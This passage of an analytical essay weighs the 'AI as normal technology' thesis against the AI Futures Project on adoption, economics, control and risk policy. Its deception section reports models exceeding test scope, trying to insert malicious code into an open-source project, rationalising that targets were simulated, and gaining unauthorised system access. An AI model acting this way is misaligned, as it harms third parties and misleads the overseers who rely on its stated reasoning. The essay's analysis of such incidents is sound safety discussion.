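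Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need the same kind of reorganisation. In AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is a regulation or some other outside constraint. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. In law, they think competition can cancel the gains, because neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can produce twice as many documents.

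Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a large part of the economy could be automated all at once. When tasks are automated, they get cheap and people move on to other work, so the set of "economically valuable" tasks keeps changing.

### Passing the bar exam

If all this is right, test scores are a poor guide to economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a problem of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers. But the exam gives a lot of weight to knowledge of legal subjects, and little to skills that are hard to test in a standard format. Language models are strongest at recalling and applying what they have memorised. A person who passes has probably picked up other skills along the way, but a model that passes may not have.

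An AI's work is easy to check when it sorts legal requests by area of law, but much harder to check when it writes a legal filing, because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Yet automating filings would change the profession far more. Forecasts also favour what is easy to measure. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance that machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam answers in maths, physics and computer science.

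Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that developers build the product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. As of April 2025, they thought such studies generally showed modest benefits, with AI mostly assisting people rather than replacing them. They named copywriters and translators among the few exceptions where job losses were substantial.

### From 40% of adults to less than 1% of productivity

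The essay's main figures on adoption come from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. It found that 39.4% used generative AI, and that 28% of those with jobs used it for work.

On the days when people used generative AI at work, 23% used it for less than 15 minutes and 52% for between 15 minutes and an hour, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). A worker who uses a chatbot for half an hour on two days of a 40-hour week uses it for 2.5% of their work time. If a quarter of all workers do the same, AI assists about 0.6% of the country's work hours. Using the actual survey answers, Bick and his colleagues put the share at between 0.5% and 3.5%.

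To get from hours to productivity, they assumed that AI makes people 25% more productive at the tasks they use it for, the median result of five randomised studies. An hour with AI would then produce as much as an hour and a quarter without it:

- low estimate: 0.5% of hours × 0.25 = 0.125%
- high estimate: 3.5% of hours × 0.25 = 0.875%

Narayanan and Kapoor quote these results as a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Nobody measured that gain. It depends on the 25% figure, and Bick and his colleagues warned that the results of small studies may not hold for the whole economy.

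In February 2025, Bick and colleagues revised the paper. They asked users how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. The time saved came to 1.4% of all work hours, including those of people who didn't use AI, and they estimated that this could raise productivity by 1.1%. They also raised the range for assisted hours to between 1% and 5%. Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published the older, lower numbers. The newer ones would have weakened their point slightly, but 1.1% is still small.

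### Adoption without permission

Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project argue that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on some of the most conservative, such as hospitals and courts buying official software. Buying a sepsis tool takes meetings, a contract, technicians and training, while a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can just type in the treatment plan. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also considers it plausible that an AI suggested the formula behind the Trump administration's tariffs of April 2025, which the government denies.

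They think AI can spread this way because it is general and somewhat like a person, so people can fit it into their work "the same way a lawyer might consult a paralegal." There is good evidence that this happens with little involvement from employers. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* notes that only 5.4% of firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024, and describes workers' use as mostly informal.

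Alexander and his co-authors also make a more radical argument. Their scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they can use a new model for AI research almost immediately. If that led to superintelligence, the companies could use it to clear the remaining obstacles to adoption, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

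Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below the 76% figure, though the two surveys presumably asked different questions.

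They make the same complaint about a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. People try widely discussed products out of curiosity, and a year later the number of users had apparently only doubled. They concede that AI adoption feels faster than the internet's did, and not just because of a bias towards the present. People had years to get used to the internet while computers and connections slowly became cheaper. Now each new AI capability arrives everywhere at once, and everyone has to keep deciding whether to use it.

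Time spent using AI is the right measure of its effect on productivity but a poor measure of its influence. Alexander and his co-authors point out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. The figure on thinking models also supports both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which meant that hardly anyone had to learn a new habit.

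The dynamo comparison has a similar weakness. Unlike a dynamo, a capable enough AI could help its owner redesign the factory by planning the new workflow, writing the software to support it and training the staff. This would speed up innovation and part of adoption, but the AI would still need a regulator's approval and a manager willing to give up the old way of working. Alexander and his co-authors expect superintelligence to persuade these people, so this part of the dispute depends on whether such an AI is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed that things would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

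### The figures for 2026

The Remote Labor Index is a much better test of practical ability than the bar exam. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*. They give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

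This still measures agents' capability on self-contained projects, not how many clients have hired them. Employees also rely on a lot of knowledge about their workplace that freelance briefs don't contain. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss the result as they did the bar exam, because the projects are real work. A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months suggests that the gap between a capable model and a useful product is closing quickly, at least for this kind of work.

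Adoption has grown far more slowly. A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not comparable, but adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months before. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which 16% of employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, and about 53% used it at least a few times a year.

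Bick and his colleagues have continued their survey. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI assisted 6.3% of work hours by the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024, which was already above the range in the Knight essay. Bick and his colleagues also report that workers' estimates of the time they save rose from 1.4% of all work hours to 2.2% over the same period. If savings kept growing by about half a percentage point a year, they would reach 10% in the early 2040s.

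AI's economic effects may not grow at a steady rate. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The share of tasks for which more than half of the workers doing them use AI is under 3%. But people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so use may deepen with experience. The survey also offers some support for the idea that risk slows adoption. Medical secretaries, who handle sensitive records, use AI at a rate of about 17%, compared with the 61% that a standard prediction based on their tasks would give.

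Some workers also use AI far more than the averages suggest. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 American adults, found that 9% of workers say AI saves them at least eight hours a week, or about one working day. This group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved, while 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. The AI Futures Project's advice to watch the most aggressive adopters therefore looks sensible.

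So far, little of this has reached profits or national output. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." The GDP figures count spending on AI whether or not the data centres prove useful.

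Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the wider construction trend would suggest. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. It also relies on companies' own explanations, which change quickly. By another firm's count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

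Lee Vinsel (2026), a scholar of technology, calls the pattern of adoption "totally normal, and boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. The figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account: capability has advanced quickly, use has grown steadily, and profits have hardly changed. But they fit *AI 2027* nearly as well, because *AI 2027* also predicts that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Four years after ChatGPT's release is also early to test a prediction about decades. Four years after Edison's power station opened, factories would have looked much the same whether electrification was going to be fast or slow.

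Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis would be seriously weakened if the delay between capability and use began to shrink sharply. Hours saved and measured productivity would have to climb steeply across many industries within a year or two of the gains in capability. It would be especially damaging if hospitals and courts began handing consequential decisions to AI that quickly, or if ordinary firms got large gains from AI without first reorganising their work. Another jump on the Remote Labor Index would not refute the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they never predicted that capabilities would stall.

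Slow growth in these figures would not refute the AI Futures Project's scenario either. That scenario starts with recursive self-improvement inside a few AI companies, and it could be well under way before a survey of medical secretaries showed anything unusual.

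## Can AI's dangers be managed without extraordinary government powers?

Slow adoption gives organisations time to find faults in AI before they trust it with anything important. But it doesn't slow down criminals, who can misuse a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a separate argument about safety. They think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that governments can manage the remaining dangers without emergency powers over who may build it.

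### Control without alignment

"AI as Normal Technology" criticizes discussions of control for focusing on two extremes. One is to align the model and leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve everything it does, which loses most of the benefit of automation. In practice, the person starts approving without looking, or a less careful competitor takes the customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the many methods in between, several of which come from engineering and cybersecurity. Audits test a system before release and periodically afterwards. Monitoring alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker stops the system when it crosses a preset limit. The principle of least privilege restricts a program's access to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. For instance, an AI that pays a company's invoices might have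 no access to payroll, stop automatically at a daily spending limit, and hold each payment overnight so that someone can cancel it. These limits would work even if the AI were badly aligned, as long as it couldn't get around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such methods largely out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Waymo was cautious with its self-driving cars and now leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that social media companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm, and that regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media more than cars. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, which the AI Futures Project considers a serious omission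 because the American armed forces depend on the same companies that sell AI to the public.

### Phishing

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. The attacker might use AI to search social media for a company's employees, pick a target, write a personal message and exploit the stolen account. Each of the first three steps could be part of an ordinary marketing campaign. The model that writes the email cannot distinguish the attack from marketing, because the plan exists only in the attacker's software.

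A developer could give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intentions. But this would violate the principle of least privilege and leave the model holding a lot of personal data that someone could steal. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the main defences downstream of the model, where attacks arrive. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training already work against human attackers, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use for alignment, which makes chatbots less offensive and deters casual wrongdoers.

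Defences outside the model work well against phishing because the request to the model looks innocent and society can survive a few successful attacks. They are less reassuring against biological weapons. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, calls these the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI only has to lower the skill an attacker needs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. That is a good reason to do both. But missing one attack in a thousand is excellent for an email filter and might not be good enough for a defence against pandemics, so it would be odd to give up the model's refusals as an extra layer.

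### The asteroid and the paperclips

Misuse involves a person with bad intentions, while in misalignment the AI itself acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk," meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 as an example of a speculative risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' imperfect measurements. Better measurements resolved the matter. But if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and better measurements won't settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore count nuclear war as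 a real risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the "paperclip maximizer" in the same category as YR4. In this thought experiment, a powerful AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so, including those that people need to survive. They think this ignores how organisations adopt technology. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave a system like it control over anything important.

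The AI Futures Project denies that the two kinds of risk are different. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and learning a single fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could change them drastically. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the distinction but puts AI in the same category as nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI. Both also object that calling a risk speculative doesn't make it small. In early March 2020, some people thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about, since nobody had shown that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess.

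The asteroid is a weak argument for putting off action. Suppose a precaution costs C, the disaster would cost L, and the chance that the threat is real is p. Acting now costs C. If people wait for research to settle the question, they pay C only if the threat is real, but there is some chance q that the precaution then comes too late. The expected cost of waiting is p(C + qL), so waiting is better only if:

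pqL < (1 − p)C

If the chance of disaster is 2%, as it was for the asteroid, and the disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the precaution, waiting makes sense only if the chance of being too late is below about 5%. Astronomers could be fairly relaxed about YR4 because they had seven years and could measure its orbit safely. With AI, the two sides disagree about whether the warning would come in time.

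Narayanan and Kapoor would object to assigning a probability to an AI catastrophe. They argue that nobody can estimate it, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They are right to distrust exact figures, but without any estimate they can't show that waiting is safe either.

Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on risks, monitoring of how people use AI, and mandatory reports of failures, which are the equivalent of more telescopes for spotting asteroids. The AI Futures Project wants people to prepare for much more capable AI now, even if it is decades away. It points out that antibiotic resistance would be easier to deal with if doctors had prescribed more carefully decades ago. The YR4 case gives no reason to delay cheap preparations like these. At most, it supports delaying expensive measures, and only while there is good reason to expect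 enough warning.

### Deception and the Mythos incident

Deceptive alignment means that an AI behaves well during testing and early use, then causes harm once it has enough power. This is a serious problem for the idea that unsafe systems will fail in low-stakes use first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they call it a "mere engineering problem." They argue that developers can examine the inside of a model, that better AI also helps to detect deception, and that there are other defences if detection fails.

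The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. But it thinks the cybersecurity methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend rest on assumptions that would fail against a superintelligence. A company can assume that its own spam filter isn't plotting against it and that hackers won't overthrow the legal system, but an intelligence agency facing a rival has to worry about disloyal agents as well as stolen passwords. AI-run defences have a similar problem, because the defender's AI and the attacker's AI might make a deal with each other if both are misaligned.

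An incident in July 2026 is relevant to both positions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI (2026) reported in October that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

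AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies and warned that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

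This supports the AI Futures Project's argument, because it shows that a model can give the right answer about harm and still do the wrong thing. The model's answers or written reasoning could badly mislead an overseer who relied on them. But it isn't evidence that the model was waiting to act until it had more power, which is the AI Futures Project's main fear.

The remedy, however, supports their view. AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected," which is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of least privilege. Following that principle would have stopped the attack on a real project. But internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and if specialists in AI safety didn't apply least privilege to a dangerous model, it is hard to be confident that ordinary companies will.

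Audits have also missed incidents. In July 2026, after an audit of roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the audit had overlooked some transcripts, and that a later scan of those found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The audits eventually found the incidents, but discovering a break-in seven months later protects people only if the damage can be reversed.

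### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience their main strategy, and divide it into four kinds of measure. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through technical expertise in government, research funding and transparency rules for developers. The third covers direct defences, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software makers to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They think the first three make sense whatever happens to AI. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and calls the pair "maybe 75% allies."

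They disagree about the fourth kind. It includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as well as more competition among developers and a variety of regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for reversible actions. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, although a government can repeal a subsidy or replace a regulator.

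The alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't be enforced in the long run. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. Governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep up, and would restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

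They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If most applications run on a handful of models, a flaw in one model exposes every application that uses it, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a country that relies on keeping a model out of the wrong hands is unprepared if the model leaks.

The AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, since it expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first. It has in mind rules for the largest developers and treaties between countries. It also doubts that wide availability makes a crisis easier to manage. A government trying to cut off money to terrorists would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

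Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that nonproliferation can't keep a capability out of reach permanently. Their argument is weaker against someone who wants only a delay, and they concede that restrictions might provide a few months. They think that time should be used to build resilience.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's economics but not their view of risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), he called their essay one of the wisest pieces of writing he had seen about AI, then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

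In their reply, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their view of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and not on slow diffusion. They then give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people expect but haven't yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that someone else might misuse.
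- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. Narayanan and Kapoor regard export controls on chips as modest, and voluntary testing before release as potentially useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. They warn that anything stricter tends to escalate. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

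Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated cybersecurity tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. These tools were freely available, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that fifteen-year-olds took down major websites in the internet's early years, and that AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They worry most about schools, hospitals and power grids.

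Their own theory of diffusion strengthens this worry. If organisations take years to adopt new technology while attackers can use it immediately, each new capability should favour attackers for a while, and the gap should be widest in places like hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor call for public investment to close this gap. But they describe the American government as bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, and say this is why extraordinary measures look tempting.

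### Two tests from 2026

AISI's latest results suggest that the gap could open quickly. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests.

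The safeguards were off and a setup error affected the test. AISI also notes in its trends report that its networks have lacked active defenders. Even so, the result supports Thompson's view of the danger. A program that carries out a whole attack is much more threatening than one that finds flaws in code, so the comparison with older tools now seems too reassuring.

It also makes resilience more urgent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, and the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence. At $168 a run, a hospital could afford to have a model attack its network, though it would still need people to fix whatever the model found. For now, the safeguards on the public versions are also an important defence, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect open-weight models to catch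 up within months, and anyone can remove the safeguards from those.

The second test came from the US government. In June 2026, an executive order proposed that developers voluntarily let officials examine leading models before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice.

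This is much like the escalation Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about a few weeks earlier. The withdrawal restricted a developer rather than anyone who had misused its models, and the executive branch acted without a new law from Congress, so it has at least two of their three marks. It also shows that a government can stop the release of a leading model very quickly, which supports the case for using restrictions to gain time. It is unclear whether those weeks made anyone safer. The episode also did not test the harder part of nonproliferation, which is stopping other countries from obtaining similar models and people from downloading them.

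### STABL

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a nonprofit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. For example, they want researchers to ask how to make slow drug trials faster and more efficient instead of treating them as a fixed limit.

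STABL will also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, to give early warning. In the first results from its open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

The founders want "a broad portfolio of defenses" centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected part. Alignment is only one part of the portfolio. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* similarly calls alignment critical but "only one part of the puzzle." A portfolio is safer than a single defence as long as its parts don't all fail together. If a model's alignment failed, locked laboratories and DNA screening would still work, but AI monitors and AI-run cyber defences might not if they ran on the same model or shared its faults. The more of its defences a society hands to AI, the more it depends on alignment.
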